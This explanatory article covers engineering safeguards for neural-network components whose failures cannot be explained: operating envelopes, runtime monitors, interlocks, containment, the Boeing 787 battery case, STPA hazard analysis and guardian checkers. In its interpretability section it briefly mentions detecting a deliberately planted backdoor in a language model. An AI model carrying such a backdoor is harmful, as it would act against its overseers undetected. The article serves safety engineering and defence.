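# Safety mitigations for AI components that cannot be fully explained

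## What can be controlled when the cause of an AI failure is unknown

Safety mitigations for opaque AI components are engineering measures that keep a system from doing harm when a component, usually a trained neural network, produces wrong outputs that nobody can explain. Some limit where the component may operate and what it may command. Others monitor it and hand control to something simpler. Still others physically block dangerous actions or limit the damage after an accident has begun, as a fire suppression system does. Most of these measures are older than machine learning. Railways, nuclear plants and aircraft have relied on them for decades, and engineers now apply them to self-driving cars, drones and other systems that contain neural networks.

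An *opaque component* is an AI component whose outputs nobody can fully explain from its internal workings. The safety measures are for opaque components that fail or make errors. A system that acts against its overseers calls for different methods.

### Why a trained network resists explanation

In conventional safety-critical software, engineers write down what the system must do (the requirements), derive specifications from them, and write code to meet the specifications. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, divide the checking of such software into three tasks: showing that the specifications fit the requirements, that the code fits the specifications, and that any code which serves no requirement, such as the unused functions of a software library, does no harm. All three tasks depend on someone being able to say what a given piece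 of the program is for.

Engineers cannot trace the individual weights of a neural network to written requirements. Developers choose the network's structure and a loss function, a formula that scores its errors on a collection of examples. An algorithm then adjusts the weights, which are millions or billions of numbers, to lower that score. Under the rules for conventional software, the whole network would count as code that serves no stated requirement. Engineers also have no strong method for showing that it does no harm on inputs they have not tried.

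*Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a study by a US National Academies committee, explains why inspecting a trained network does little to reveal gaps in what it has learned. Researchers can see that an image network extracts informative features, but they struggle to determine how it defines each feature or where the feature stops applying. The training data are also a poor guide to the gaps, because images contain so many pixels that every input lies far from every other, and because developers often reuse data collected for another purpose. Current methods also have difficulty determining whether a new input resembles anything in the training set. In one demonstration, a change invisible to the human eye made AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, label a school bus an ostrich.

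The committee compares an error rate of 5 percent, which counts as excellent on the image-recognition test ImageNet, with the failure rates below 10⁻⁹ that safety engineers expect of critical subsystems. The comparison is loose, because one rate measures wrong labels per picture and the other measures subsystem failures. But the gap of more than seven orders of magnitude is large enough to matter despite this, and testing alone cannot close it because that would take far too many trials.

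*Correctness, confidence, and context* (2026), the text of a keynote at the software engineering conference FSE, points out that unspoken knowledge, much of it personal and subjective, shapes conventional software as well as AI. Requirements documents for conventional software never included everything. But engineers get confidence in that software from reasoning, domain knowledge and expert judgement, while the output of generative AI is a statistical prediction.

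### Before use and after an accident

Opacity causes trouble at two different times, and the two troubles need separate treatment.

Explaining why a component gave one particular output in an accident is a much narrower task than verifying the component before use, which means showing that it will behave acceptably on every input it might receive. Investigators can therefore sometimes find a useful explanation even when verification is infeasible. If the sensor data was recorded, engineers can replay the moment, alter the scene and find out which object caused the network's error.

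The cause of a failure can be hard to find even when the code is readable. Horizon, the British Post Office's accounting system, was conventional software, and its failures led to miscarriages of justice, yet it was very difficult to demonstrate those failures conclusively. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude from this that logging, though it seems auxiliary, may deserve the same care as the safety-critical parts of a system, because investigators will depend on it.

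A designer knows from the first day that nobody can verify the network and can plan safeguards around that, but an operator discovers that a cause is unknown only after something has gone wrong. When investigators cannot locate a fault in the weights, they have nothing specific to fix, and the operator loses the benefit of a repair. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model by Bishop in which finding and fixing faults significantly raises long-run safety, even if the fleet keeps operating after the discovery and the repairs are imperfect. Retraining the network may remove the bad behaviour, but it may also change behaviour elsewhere.

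Mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside a network, might one day help with both problems, but by late 2026 it was still far from verifying a large network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers can extract millions of features from a language model's internal activity and trace some of the computation behind a single output word. In one experiment, they could tell almost perfectly from the internal activity whether a deliberately planted backdoor had fired. But the explanations remain partial. Preparing one family of tools for a model of nine billion weights can take thousands of hours of processor time, which makes it infeasible for the largest models, and a tool that works on one set of inputs can stop working on another without warning. Even for small networks, three research groups in turn explained how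 they learn a type of algebraic operation, and each later group found the earlier accounts incomplete. Most of this work also concerns transformers, the design behind language models, while large-scale studies of modern convolutional networks, a common design for vision, are scarce. Two leading teams have also changed their priorities. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) explains Google DeepMind's move from ambitious reverse-engineering towards directly useful problems, and *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports a similar shift at Anthropic, partly towards forensic work on why models behaved in unwanted ways. This work helps investigators more than engineers who must approve a component in advance, and Barez and colleagues recommend treating interpretability as one layer of protection among several.

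### From cause to harm

Safeguards are possible because an accident takes several steps. Specialists in dependable computing call the origin of the problem a fault. A fault produces an error, which is a wrong value somewhere inside the system, and the error may lead to a failure, in which the system departs from the behaviour that people specified or expected. The failure of a part is a fault in the whole system. For example, when a car's neural network labels a pedestrian as a vehicle, the network's failure is a fault in the car, but the car may still behave correctly.

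When an opaque component fails, an internal cause produces a wrong output, the wrong output can create a hazard, and the hazard can lead to harm. *Harm* means injury to people or damage to property or the environment. A *hazard* is a system state that can lead to harm, whatever caused that state. A *safeguard* is any measure that stops a wrong output from becoming a hazard, or a hazard from becoming harm.

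Only the link between internal cause and wrong output requires knowledge of the network to break. Engineers would have to find the flaw in the weights and remove it, or show that no flaw exists, and Bloomfield and Rushby consider that infeasible for AI at present. Engineers can break the later links without knowing the cause. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, a drone is safe as long as it stays inside a given block of airspace. A conventional navigation system compares the drone's position with the boundary, and a conventional guidance system takes over when the drone is about to cross it. The comparison does not depend on whether the network misread the wind, met a scene unlike its training data, or has a flaw that is never found.

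Fire suppression follows the same approach later in the chain of events. A designer first tries to remove the fuel and ignition sources. If that is impossible or insufficient, the designer adds a suppression system, which puts out a fire without any information about what lit it. Bloomfield and Rushby add that the suppression system creates new hazards because it can also fail.

Safeguards that respond to hazards can also help when no component is broken. Some accidents happen because components that each work as designed interact in a way nobody foresaw. Bloomfield and Rushby say this was wholly or partly the case in disasters such as Three Mile Island and the loss of Air France flight 447. A limit on temperature or altitude still applies in such cases, even though the AI has made no mistake that a check on its outputs could catch.

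In March 2018, an Uber self-driving car struck and killed a woman who was walking a bicycle in Arizona. Its radar had classified her as a vehicle 5.6 seconds before the impact. The lidar, a laser-based sensor, classified her as "other" at 5.2 seconds and a vehicle at 4.2, then alternated between the two before switching to a bicycle at 2.6 seconds, "unknown" at 1.5 and a bicycle again at 1.2. Because the label kept changing, the car's tracking software never established a path for her. Explaining the changes would require examining how the classifiers work internally, but a safeguard could have been added without that explanation. The sensors had detected something for more than five seconds, so a simpler function could have braked for any persistent object in the car's path, whatever its label. It would also have braked unnecessarily for some objects, as crude safeguards usually do.

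The main kinds of safeguard act on the chain as follows:

- An *operating envelope*, the set of conditions and commands within which the component may act, keeps it out of situations where a wrong output would be dangerous. For vehicles, engineers call the conditions the *operational design domain*.
- A *runtime monitor*, a separate function that checks the component's outputs or the system's state during operation, catches a wrong output before it creates a hazard. A *fallback controller*, simpler and well verified, takes over when the monitor objects.
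- An *interlock*, a device that physically prevents a dangerous action unless set conditions hold, does the same job without relying on the AI's software.
- *Containment*, such as enclosures, venting and fire suppression, limits the damage once a hazardous event has begun.

Control must pass to the fallback controller while the system is still in a *recoverable state*, one from which the fallback controller can keep it safe. The handover often ends in a *safe state*, the condition to which designers bring a system after a failure, such as stopped, disconnected or landed. A failed train is in a safe state once it stops. An aircraft cannot stop in mid-flight, so choosing its safe state takes more thought.

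These controls work only if someone has defined in advance what counts as unsafe. A monitor can enforce a specific limit, such as a minimum distance or a maximum temperature, but not a vague instruction such as "drive sensibly". The safeguard must also detect the hazard without depending on the part that failed. If the monitor reads the same faulty sensor as the network, both go wrong together. Engineers call this a *common-cause failure*, in which one event disables several safeguards at once. Each safeguard has a *probability of failure on demand*, the chance that it does not work when needed. When safeguards can fail together, simply multiplying these probabilities does not give the chance that they all fail.

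Engineers then have to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. The National Academies define risk by how often harm occurs and how severe it is, and call a system safe when its risk is below the level that society tolerates in that setting. That level differs even for the same aircraft in commercial and military use. Engineers make their argument in a *safety case*, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A safety case doesn't have to explain every component, but it must give good reasons to believe that the safeguards will work.

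### How far to trust the AI itself

A designer has to decide how much of the safety case should depend on the AI. Bloomfield and Rushby name two positions.

The *dependability view* is that engineers should trust the AI as little as possible and guard it with simpler systems that they understand almost completely. On this view, they can then have strong assurance in the whole system, meaning well-founded confidence that dangerous failures will be rare enough, while making only weak assumptions about the AI. Engineers already used this approach for off-the-shelf programs and for "software of uncertain pedigree", code that they had to include in critical systems without knowing how it was built.

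Nuclear power stations use this layered arrangement without any AI. An operational control system runs the plant. A limitation system intervenes to keep the plant running if it nears the edge of its safe range. A shutdown system stops the plant if it crosses safety limits. The safety goals depend only on the shutdown system. The limitation system almost certainly reduces the number of emergency shutdowns, which are disruptive and expensive, but nobody has to prove that it is nearly perfect. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that AI could occupy the upper layers of a similar arrangement in a car.

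The *trustworthiness view* is that assurance should come from the AI itself, because careful training, fine-tuning, built-in guardrails and automated examination will make its errors rare. This view is appealing when a general-purpose language model does nearly all of a system's work, since the system then has very little conventional engineering to guard against the model's errors.

Bloomfield and Rushby objected in 2024 that people who take the trustworthiness view often fail to assess realistically what harm could follow and how much confidence its prevention requires. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), they urge engineers to build systems that use AI safely instead of pursuing safe AI, treating the AI parts as "untrusted black boxes" under external checks. Their reason is that further training suppresses bad outputs only imperfectly, because a language model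 has huge numbers of defects, each of them rare.

Some practitioners have reached the same position on their own. In the interview study *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), a specialist in modernising business software said "I don't trust AI at all" and relied on human validation, risk assessment and quality gates. An engineer with experience of autonomous subsea vehicles said that trustworthiness is not inherent in a system, so people have to build it in. Because these interviews only record what engineers believe, they do not establish that the gates work.

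The dependability view is the easy choice when it is available, but sometimes a guard can't get the information it needs. To determine whether an action is safe, it needs accurate information about the state of the world. Ordinary navigation equipment provides this for the drone in its block of airspace. A guard for a car in city traffic has to locate other road users, which conventional software can do only crudely. More accurate perception will probably require a neural network in the guard, and then nobody can fully verify the guard.

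Bloomfield and Rushby describe a spectrum of how much "credit" a safety case takes for the AI's own reliability, from none at the dependability end to full credit at the other. In between, a guard may use some AI for perception while a simpler or differently built system guards it in turn, and so on down to a last layer of conventional engineering. They place themselves near the dependability end but say that both views have merit when carried out well. Their concession that guards may use AI for perception is still important, because it means that the machines hardest to guard from outside, those that move among people in open surroundings, are also the ones whose designers have the strongest reason to rely on the AI.

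## Decide whether to act before the cause is known: the Boeing 787 battery

When a component fails for unknown reasons, its operator can keep the system out of service until the cause is found, or add safeguards and resume. Aviation regulators faced this choice in 2013 after batteries failed on the Boeing 787. They let the aircraft fly again within about three months, and investigators never established what had started the failures.

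### Two failures in nine days

The Boeing 787 carries two large lithium-ion batteries of the same model. The main battery provides backup power, and the other starts the auxiliary power unit, a small engine in the tail that supplies electricity. Each battery has eight cells filled with flammable electrolyte. A short circuit inside a cell can heat it until its own chemical reactions raise the temperature and pressure further, a process called thermal runaway. The cell then vents hot gas and electrolyte through a safety valve.

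On 7 January 2013, cleaners found smoke in a Japan Airlines 787 parked in Boston. The aircraft had flown only 169 hours, according to *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014), the final report of the US National Transportation Safety Board. A mechanic saw two small flames at the battery for the auxiliary power unit and could not put them out with an extinguisher. Fire crews took about an hour and forty minutes to bring the fire under control.

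On 16 January, the main battery of an All Nippon Airways 787 failed as the aircraft climbed through 32,000 feet. The crew smelled burning and landed at Takamatsu 20 minutes after the first warning. Four of the 137 people on board suffered minor injuries in the evacuation. The Japan Transport Safety Board's *Aircraft Serious Incident Investigation Report* (2014) found that this battery had gone into thermal runaway but had not caused a fire.

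The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the American 787s the same day, and other countries followed. Regulators did not know the cause, but they could see that the batteries were failing far more often than Boeing had predicted.

### What Boeing had predicted

During certification, Boeing estimated that a cell would vent about once in 10 million flight hours. The worldwide fleet had flown fewer than 52,000 hours when the second battery failed. The Japan Transport Safety Board put the observed rate at 4 × 10⁻⁵ per flight hour, 400 times Boeing's estimate. Two events are too few to measure a rate accurately, but enough to reject that estimate. If it had been right, the chance of two ventings in so few hours would have been below one in ten thousand.

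The estimate came from GS Yuasa, the battery's manufacturer, which had about 14,000 similar industrial cells in service and knew of no failures among them. If no failures occur in *T* hours, a standard statistical model of rare events gives an upper limit on the failure rate of −ln(1 − *C*)/*T*, where *C* is the confidence level, which GS Yuasa set at 60 percent. The Japanese investigators objected that it should have used 90 or 95 percent, but even 95 percent would have raised the limit only about threefold. Most of the error probably came from treating industrial and aircraft use as alike. The industrial and aircraft cells had different active ingredients, and the NTSB found no documented comparison of their expected loads and surroundings.

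Boeing also misjudged what would happen after a cell failed. In 2006, GS Yuasa drove a nail into one cell of a battery to cause a short circuit. The cell released smoke, but its neighbours did not vent. Boeing concluded from this test and the record of the industrial cells that an internal short circuit would affect only one cell and cause no fire. But GS Yuasa had tested a pre-production battery below its maximum operating temperature, without the wire that connects the battery case to the aircraft's electrical ground.

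After the incidents, Japanese investigators pierced a cell in each of three batteries. Thermal runaway spread to other cells in the two batteries with grounded cases, one at 70 °C and the other at 30 °C, but not in the ungrounded battery at 30 °C. In a US test, it spread to every cell of an ungrounded battery at 70 °C. Either a ground connection or a high temperature could therefore be enough to spread the failure, and the 2006 test had included neither.

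### The search for a cause

The NTSB ruled out overcharging, external short circuits, external heating and several other explanations for the Boston fire. It traced the failure to an internal short circuit in cell 5 or cell 6, but the heat had destroyed the evidence of what caused the short. The Japanese investigators traced the failure in their case to cell 6 and were left with three possible causes: deposits of metallic lithium, a stray piece of metal, or damage to the separator (the film that keeps the electrodes apart). They suspected that cold weather contributed, but could not confirm any of the three.

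Investigators also disagreed about the possible causes. The NTSB had seen wrinkled electrodes and airborne welding debris at the battery factory and concluded that such defects could lead to short circuits. The French accident investigation agency, BEA, replied that nobody had found debris when taking the Boston battery apart or proved that the wrinkles caused lithium deposits. It also suspected brief electrical disturbances that the flight-test equipment was too slow to record. The BEA considered the short circuit only a "way point" in the chain of events, so it thought the NTSB's findings should have said that the root cause was unknown. The NTSB admitted this in its analysis but left it out of its formal findings.

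Boeing and the FAA acted before they knew what had caused the battery's short circuit. *Lessons Learned from the Boeing 787 Incidents* (2013), the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's record of a congressional hearing, explains that they understood the sequence of events and had narrowed the cause to four or five possibilities. Boeing submitted a plan on 17 February, and the FAA approved the final design on 19 April. Ethiopian Airlines resumed flights on 28 April, and by 5 June all 50 aircraft had the modified batteries. The Japanese and American final reports came out more than a year later.

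### Which link each change breaks

In the 787, an unknown defect led to a short circuit in one battery cell. The heat spread to other cells, and the battery released smoke, heat and electrolyte into the aircraft. Boeing made changes to address each step in this failure. Its March 2013 announcement, reprinted by the trade site EEPower, describes most of them.

Boeing lowered the battery's highest permitted charge, raised the lowest, and made the charging cycle gentler. These changes put less electrical stress on the cells, which could keep the hidden defect from causing a short circuit. The manufacturer also added tests, including one that lasts 14 days with hourly readings of each cell's discharge rate. All these measures address possible causes, so they help only if the real defect responds to electrical stress or shows up in the tests.

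**The new design separates the cells better.** An electrical insulator now surrounds each cell, and further insulation limits the heat that passes between cells. Heat-resistant sleeves protect the wiring, and holes in the battery case let hot gas out. These changes help keep a failure from spreading from one cell to the next, whatever made the first cell fail. The Japan Transport Safety Board notes that the new installation also electrically isolates the battery from its grounded enclosure, which removes the current path that had helped spread the failure in the board's tests.

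If all eight cells fail anyway, a sealed stainless steel box protects the electronics around the battery. The box also prevents fire by keeping out oxygen, whereas fire suppression in a grid battery acts after a fire has started. In Boeing's tests, the box contained the failure of all eight cells, and no fire started when engineers put flammable gas and an ignition source inside. Boeing set the design load at 1.5 times the greatest force it expected from a battery failure, and the box held until the pressure exceeded three times the design load.

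Hot gas trapped in the battery's sealed enclosure would be dangerous, so the enclosure vents to the outside of the aircraft. When the pressure rises, a thin metal disc bursts and releases the gas through a titanium duct, which keeps smoke out of the cabin. The disc responds directly to pressure, so no sensor or software has to detect the failure.

The US Department of Transportation's summary of the FAA directive lists the same layers: fewer cell failures, less spread of failure from cell to cell, and containment of whatever the battery releases. The NTSB notes that the FAA's special conditions for the battery had not required a design that could withstand thermal runaway of every cell.

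### The first test in service

On 14 January 2014, a mechanic preparing a Japan Airlines 787 at Narita saw smoke coming out of the aircraft. One cell of the main battery had vented inside the new enclosure, and the gas had left the aircraft through the duct. The other seven cells still produced normal voltage.

The event is good evidence that the enclosure and vent work when one cell fails. The evidence that they work when all eight fail still comes from Boeing's ground tests. The event is weaker evidence that the new insulation works, because the old design had also sometimes confined a failure to one cell. The first layer failed, since the narrower charge range and stricter factory tests did not prevent the venting.

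Those changes may still have made ventings rarer. By then the fleet had flown about 250,000 hours, roughly 200,000 of them with the new batteries. One venting in 200,000 hours is about an eighth of the earlier rate, but still some 50 times the rate originally predicted. With only three ventings in total, the improvement could easily be luck. If the rate had not changed at all, there would still be about a one in nine chance of at least two of the three happening in the first 52,000 hours.

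### Can knowing the consequences replace knowing the cause?

A repair made before the cause is known may miss the fault, and at Narita it probably did. The Japanese investigators noticed that Boeing's diagram of possible causes did not include cold temperatures, although all three failures happened in January. They asked the FAA to make Boeing continue studying the short circuits, and BEA urged the manufacturers to do the same. Without knowing the cause, engineers cannot tell which batteries are most at risk or whether failures will become more common with age. They also cannot rule out a condition that would make both batteries fail together.

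The engineers didn't need to know the cause to protect the aircraft. They knew how the failure spread, and a battery can release only a limited amount of energy. Each battery stores about 2.2 kilowatt-hours of electrical energy, based on its rated voltage and capacity. Reactions among the cell materials add heat, and the electrolyte would add more if it had oxygen to burn, but the amount of material is fixed. Engineers can also force the failure by piercing or heating a cell, then measure the gas and heat it releases. The enclosure has to withstand the same gas and heat whether a metal particle or a lithium deposit caused the short circuit.

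I find this reply convincing for fire and smoke, but it has a condition that the history of the battery makes plain.

Boeing had also believed during certification that it knew the consequences of a battery failure, and it was wrong. In 2013, it stopped relying on a prediction of how far the failure would spread and designed the enclosure for the failure of every cell. ARP 4754, an aerospace guideline that the NTSB quotes, had already suggested this approach. Under the guideline, where a wrong assumption could seriously reduce safety, designers can show that the system limits the consequences of the error.

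The NTSB blamed the Boston fire on Boeing's failure to design for the worst effects of a short circuit, and on the FAA's failure to notice this. It recommended that manufacturers test a battery by forcing one cell into thermal runaway, with the battery installed as it would be on the aircraft and under the conditions that produce the most severe outcome. It also recommended monitoring each cell's temperature and voltage and recording any values beyond the limits. The Japanese investigators also asked for a review of the estimated failure rate and for tests that simulate actual flight.

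They also found a consequence that the enclosure does not address. When a cell vents, a switch inside the battery tends to open and cut off the battery's output, which the designers had not intended. The aircraft may then be safe from fire but without its main backup battery, which would be grave if other power sources had already failed. The Japanese investigators asked the FAA to assess this risk. Engineers who base decisions on a failure's consequences therefore have to include the loss of the component's function.

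### What carries over to an opaque AI component

The failure rate alone justified grounding the 787, but returning it to service required evidence that it could survive another battery failure. The same approach suits an AI component that fails for unknown reasons, provided that the system can stop safely.

Engineers tested the battery by driving a nail into a cell. They can test a network in a similar way by replacing its output with a harmful command and checking whether the rest of the system prevents harm. They should use the complete system, because the 2006 test misled Boeing partly by leaving out a single wire. As with the battery's failure estimate, a network's good record in one setting is weak evidence of its failure rate in another.

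Physics limits the worst-case harm from a battery, but the harm a software output can do depends on what the software controls. Suppose a network sets the dose on a drug pump. If the pump holds only a harmless quantity, the worst output is harmless too. If the same network can order refills, that limit is gone, although nothing inside the network has changed. Designers of AI systems usually have to create the limit themselves, by setting operating limits on what the component may command.

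Even with such limits, the worst case is harder to test for a network than for the battery. Engineers can make all eight cells fail on purpose, but they cannot try every long sequence of commands that each look reasonable but could together cause harm. Pressure from a venting cell also opens the disc, whereas a wrong command may not differ physically from a right one and so may not trigger a safeguard. The case for acting before the cause is known is therefore strongest where an AI component works through equipment with narrow physical limits, and weakest where its outputs can set off actions that nobody has listed in advance.

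## List what the component could do wrong and match a safeguard to each

Engineers can list every output a neural network can send, even if they can't explain why it would send one, because they built the connections that carry its outputs. They assume that the component may produce any of these outputs at any time. For each output, they ask what hazard could follow and what safeguard would stop it. A good test record doesn't remove anything from the list, because the list covers everything the component could do, however unlikely.

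This is normal for conventional equipment too. *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (Braband and Schäbe, 2020) points out that hazard analysis treats every control system as a black box, because only the consequences of its misbehaviour matter at that stage. The hazards are also mostly familiar. *Applications of CAST to Understand and Mitigate Risks in AI Systems* (Walsh and Schulker, 2025) studied 100 incidents in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm, and found 7 kinds of loss and 14 hazards, none of them specific to AI. For moving machines, a common hazard was failing to keep a minimum distance from something. An engineer who puts a network into an existing kind of machine can therefore start with that machine's known hazards.

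The textbook chapter *Safety* recommends both starting from each way a prediction could be wrong to find the hazards that follow, and starting from each hazard to find the mistakes that could produce it. Neither method guarantees a complete list.

### An example: the battery controller

Suppose a power company stores electricity in a shipping container filled with racks of lithium-ion cells. A neural network controls how fast the cells charge or discharge. It receives electricity prices, grid demand, and the cells' voltage and temperature. Every second it outputs one number, the current for each rack in amperes, which is positive for charging and negative for discharging. A power converter carries out the command. The permitted range is −200 to +200 amperes, a range chosen for illustration.

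Engineers understand the physical dangers well, even though they cannot fully explain the network. Charging a full cell pushes its voltage too high and can start thermal runaway, the process that destroyed the Boeing 787 batteries. Charging a cell below freezing can deposit metallic lithium inside it, which may cause a short circuit weeks later. Draining a cell too far damages it and makes the next charge dangerous. Too much current in either direction overheats cells and cables.

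The network can go wrong in several ways:

- **Its output is outside the permitted range.** The network asks for 900 amperes. A check needs only the two limits to catch this.
- **Its output is within range but wrong for the situation.** A charging current of 150 amperes is ordinary for half-full cells at 20 °C, but dangerous for full cells or frozen ones. A check has to know the state of the cells.
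- **Its output is late or frozen.** The network gets stuck at +150 amperes, and the converter goes on charging after the cells are full. This is harder to notice than a wild value, because 150 amperes was correct when the network chose it.
- **Its output oscillates.** The network switches between +200 and −200 amperes every second. Each command may be acceptable alone, but the constant reversals heat and wear out the equipment. A check has to compare several commands to see the problem.
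- **It produces no output.** The cells may be perfectly safe, but a hospital that relies on the container for backup power is not.

### Finding unsafe commands without a theory of their causes

*System-theoretic process analysis* (STPA) is a systematic way to make this list. It treats accidents as failures to keep a system under control, so it also covers accidents in which no part has broken. Analysts name the losses and hazards they want to prevent, then draw a diagram showing which equipment each controller commands and what feedback the controller receives. They then look for ways each command could be unsafe.

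The *STPA Handbook* by Leveson and Thomas (2018) lists four ways a controller can go wrong. It can fail to give a needed command, give a command that is unsafe in the circumstances, give a suitable command at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or continue a command for too long or stop it too soon. If the command includes an amount, analysts also consider whether it could be too large, too small or in the wrong direction. The battery controller's errors all fit these categories. A demand for 900 amperes is too large, a frozen charging command lasts too long, and oscillation is a series of commands that each stop too soon. Oscillation still deserves its own entry, because an analyst who considers one command at a time could easily miss it.

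An entry in the analysis might read: "The network commands charging while a cell is at its maximum voltage, which leads to overcharging." This entry names the controller, the command, the circumstances and the hazard. It must give the actual circumstances, even if the controller has inferred different ones. In Leveson and Thomas's example of an automatic aircraft brake, the analyst should write that it brakes during a normal takeoff. If the analyst added that the brake had wrongly determined that the aircraft was landing, the entry would confuse the unsafe command with its cause.

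This rule suits the method to opaque components because analysts can write the entry without knowing why the network would give the command. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) applies the same step to the most advanced AI systems and also leaves causes aside at this stage. Analysts can then reverse the entry to get a requirement, in this case that the network must not command charging while any cell is at its maximum voltage. A safeguard can enforce that requirement whatever led to the command.

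Analysts keep an entry on the list even if a safeguard already covers it, because in STPA they consider the worst case, in which the safeguard fails. They can also ask the same four questions about the safeguard. Thomas (2018) uses the 787 as a teaching example, in which a computer monitors the battery bay for smoke and operates fans and valves to clear it. If a battery failure also cut the power to that computer, the command to clear the smoke would never arrive.

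In the next step of STPA, analysts look for reasons each unsafe command might occur, and opacity does hinder them here. They can still examine faulty sensors, delayed readings and a converter that fails to carry out commands, but they cannot divide the network's reasoning into parts and check each one. Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026), in *RL-STPA*, use experiments instead. They trained a network to fly a simulated delivery drone and split the mission into takeoff and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing. Their method then varies the conditions in each phase to find which ones correlate with unsafe actions, with winds of up to 40 miles per hour, sensor delays of up to five frames, and up to half the field of view blocked. The correlations help to set operating limits, but Senczyszyn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot give formal guarantees for an arbitrary network.

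They split up the mission because examining every action in every state quickly becomes unmanageable. The battery is easier to analyze because it has one command and a few dangerous conditions, such as full, empty, hot and cold, but someone still has to think of those conditions. Leveson and Thomas describe their four categories as provably complete. That is true of the ways a command can be unsafe, but not of the circumstances that make it unsafe. An analyst who follows the method correctly but forgets about cold weather will still have a gap in the list.

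### Choosing among safeguards

Most hazards have several possible safeguards. *MIL-STD-882E*, the US Department of Defense's standard for system safety, ranks them in decreasing order of effectiveness:

1. Remove the hazard by choosing a different design or material. If the converter physically cannot deliver more than 200 amperes, a command for 900 is harmless.
2. If that is not feasible, change the design to make an accident less likely or less severe. The company could choose cells that release less heat when they fail, or put more space between racks.
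3. Add engineered features or devices that interrupt the accident, such as a switch that disconnects a rack when a cell's voltage gets too high.
4. Add warning devices that alert people to the hazard.
5. Rely on signs, procedures, training and protective equipment.

The ranking comes from the 2012 edition. The current edition, the Air Force's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023), keeps the aim of eliminating hazards where possible and minimising the remaining risks.

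Warnings and training come last because they leave the hazard in place and depend on somebody responding correctly every time. AcqNotes' *System Safety Precedence*, a guide for people who buy military equipment, notes that both are open to human error and that the benefit of training is lost when trained staff leave. Under the standard, warnings and training can never justify classing a hazard as eliminated. Engineers should also avoid relying only on signs, procedures, training and protective equipment where an accident, such as a fire in a battery container, could kill someone.

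Automation makes human supervision even less reliable. Kroll and Berzins (2022), in *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, list the usual reasons. Supervisors come to depend on the automation, tire of watching it or hearing its alarms, misunderstand which mode it is in, and lose their skills through lack of practice. In an incident Walsh and Schulker analysed, a health system used an algorithm to choose patients for extra care, enrolling the highest-scoring patients automatically and referring others to doctors for evaluation. The algorithm predicted insurance costs as a stand-in for medical need, so it underestimated the needs of Black patients. The doctors could have corrected this, but they trusted the algorithm and showed a similar bias.

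Because the battery network is opaque, an operator who sees it make an unusual choice cannot tell whether the choice is a clever way to save money or a mistake. A new command comes every second, so there is also no time to find out. Alarms and training are still worth having, especially for firefighters, who need to know what is inside the container before they open it.

The table applies the ranking to the battery controller. The safeguards are candidates, and most rows need more than one.

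| Wrong output | Hazard | Candidate safeguards, most preferred first |
|---|---|---|
| Demands 900 amperes | Cells and cables overheat | Converter that cannot deliver more than 200 amperes; fuse; software limit on the command |
| Charges full cells | Overcharging, then thermal runaway | Cells that release less heat; switch that disconnects the rack at maximum cell voltage; high-voltage alarm |
| Charges cells below freezing | Lithium deposits, then a possible short circuit | Insulated and heated container; charging limit that falls with cell temperature |
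| Discharges nearly empty cells | Cell damage and a dangerous next charge | Switch that disconnects the rack at minimum cell voltage; block on recharging until someone has inspected the cells |
| Freezes while charging | Overcharging | Commands that expire unless renewed; voltage switch, in case the network keeps renewing the same wrong value |
| Oscillates between charging and discharging | Overheating and worn equipment | Converter that changes current only slowly; limit on the number of reversals |
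| Sends nothing | Loss of backup power | Second power source; simple charging schedule that takes over |

Gas vents, barriers between racks and fire suppression belong in every row where the failure can end in thermal runaway. They also protect against a fire that no row covers, one caused by a manufacturing defect in a cell while the network is working correctly.

The standard normally ranks risks by combining the severity of an accident with its probability. At this stage, the engineers have no trustworthy probability for any of the network's mistakes, so they can assume that each one will happen and deal with the most severe consequences first.

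### When a guardian makes the black box acceptable

Several safeguards in the table check the network's command and block it if it is dangerous. Braband and Schäbe explain why such a check can be enough to make an unexplained component acceptable. LDRA, a vendor of software-testing tools, calls the checking system a *guardian* on its page *How software segregation minimizes the impact of AI/ML on safety-critical software*.

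Their argument begins with the *safety integrity level*, a grade from 1 to 4 that standards such as IEC 61508 use to describe how dependable a safety function must be. Assessors set the grade according to the consequences of failure, so they can do this without knowing how the component works inside. But showing through experience that the component meets the grade takes, by Braband and Schäbe's figures, about 3 million hours without failure for level 1 and 300 million for level 4. A single battery container would need more than 300 years to reach even the lower figure.

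The alternative is to analyse the AI's mathematical model in depth. Braband and Schäbe try this on a toy classifier that sorts objects into "left" and "right" using a single measurement. They have to assume they know the correct statistical model, and the calculation is still complicated. In a follow-up article, *Anwendung Künstlicher Intelligenz in der Bahntechnik für sicherheitsrelevante Anwendungen* (2022), they consider testing a frozen network on a large sample. If it gets all *n* test decisions right, its error probability is below 3/*n* with 95 percent confidence. But this holds only if the sample represents everything the network will encounter and the environment does not change afterwards.

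They see only two ways to avoid this work. Either the AI's mistakes have no critical consequences, or a sufficiently simple conventional system checks the AI's decisions and blocks every dangerous one. In the second case, the conventional system is fully responsible for safety and must meet the required integrity level by itself. An unreliable network then can't make the system unsafe, although a bad one will make it useless.

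Railway engineers have tried this arrangement. CLEARSY's *How can Artificial Intelligence and railway safety be reconciled?* (2026) describes a network that examines camera images and proposes that the track ahead is clear. An independent controller then checks the proposed path against rules about the distance between the rails, their curvature and whether they run parallel. CLEARSY's *Artificial Intelligence and safety* (2025) reports that the method succeeded in a study for the International Union of Railways, though the company is assessing its own method.

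**The argument works only if the guardian can recognise every dangerous output from outside the network.** Suppose two situations produce identical readings, but the same command is safe in one and dangerous in the other. The guardian must either block the safe command or let the dangerous one through. More reliable guardian software does not help, because the guardian still lacks the information needed to distinguish the two situations.

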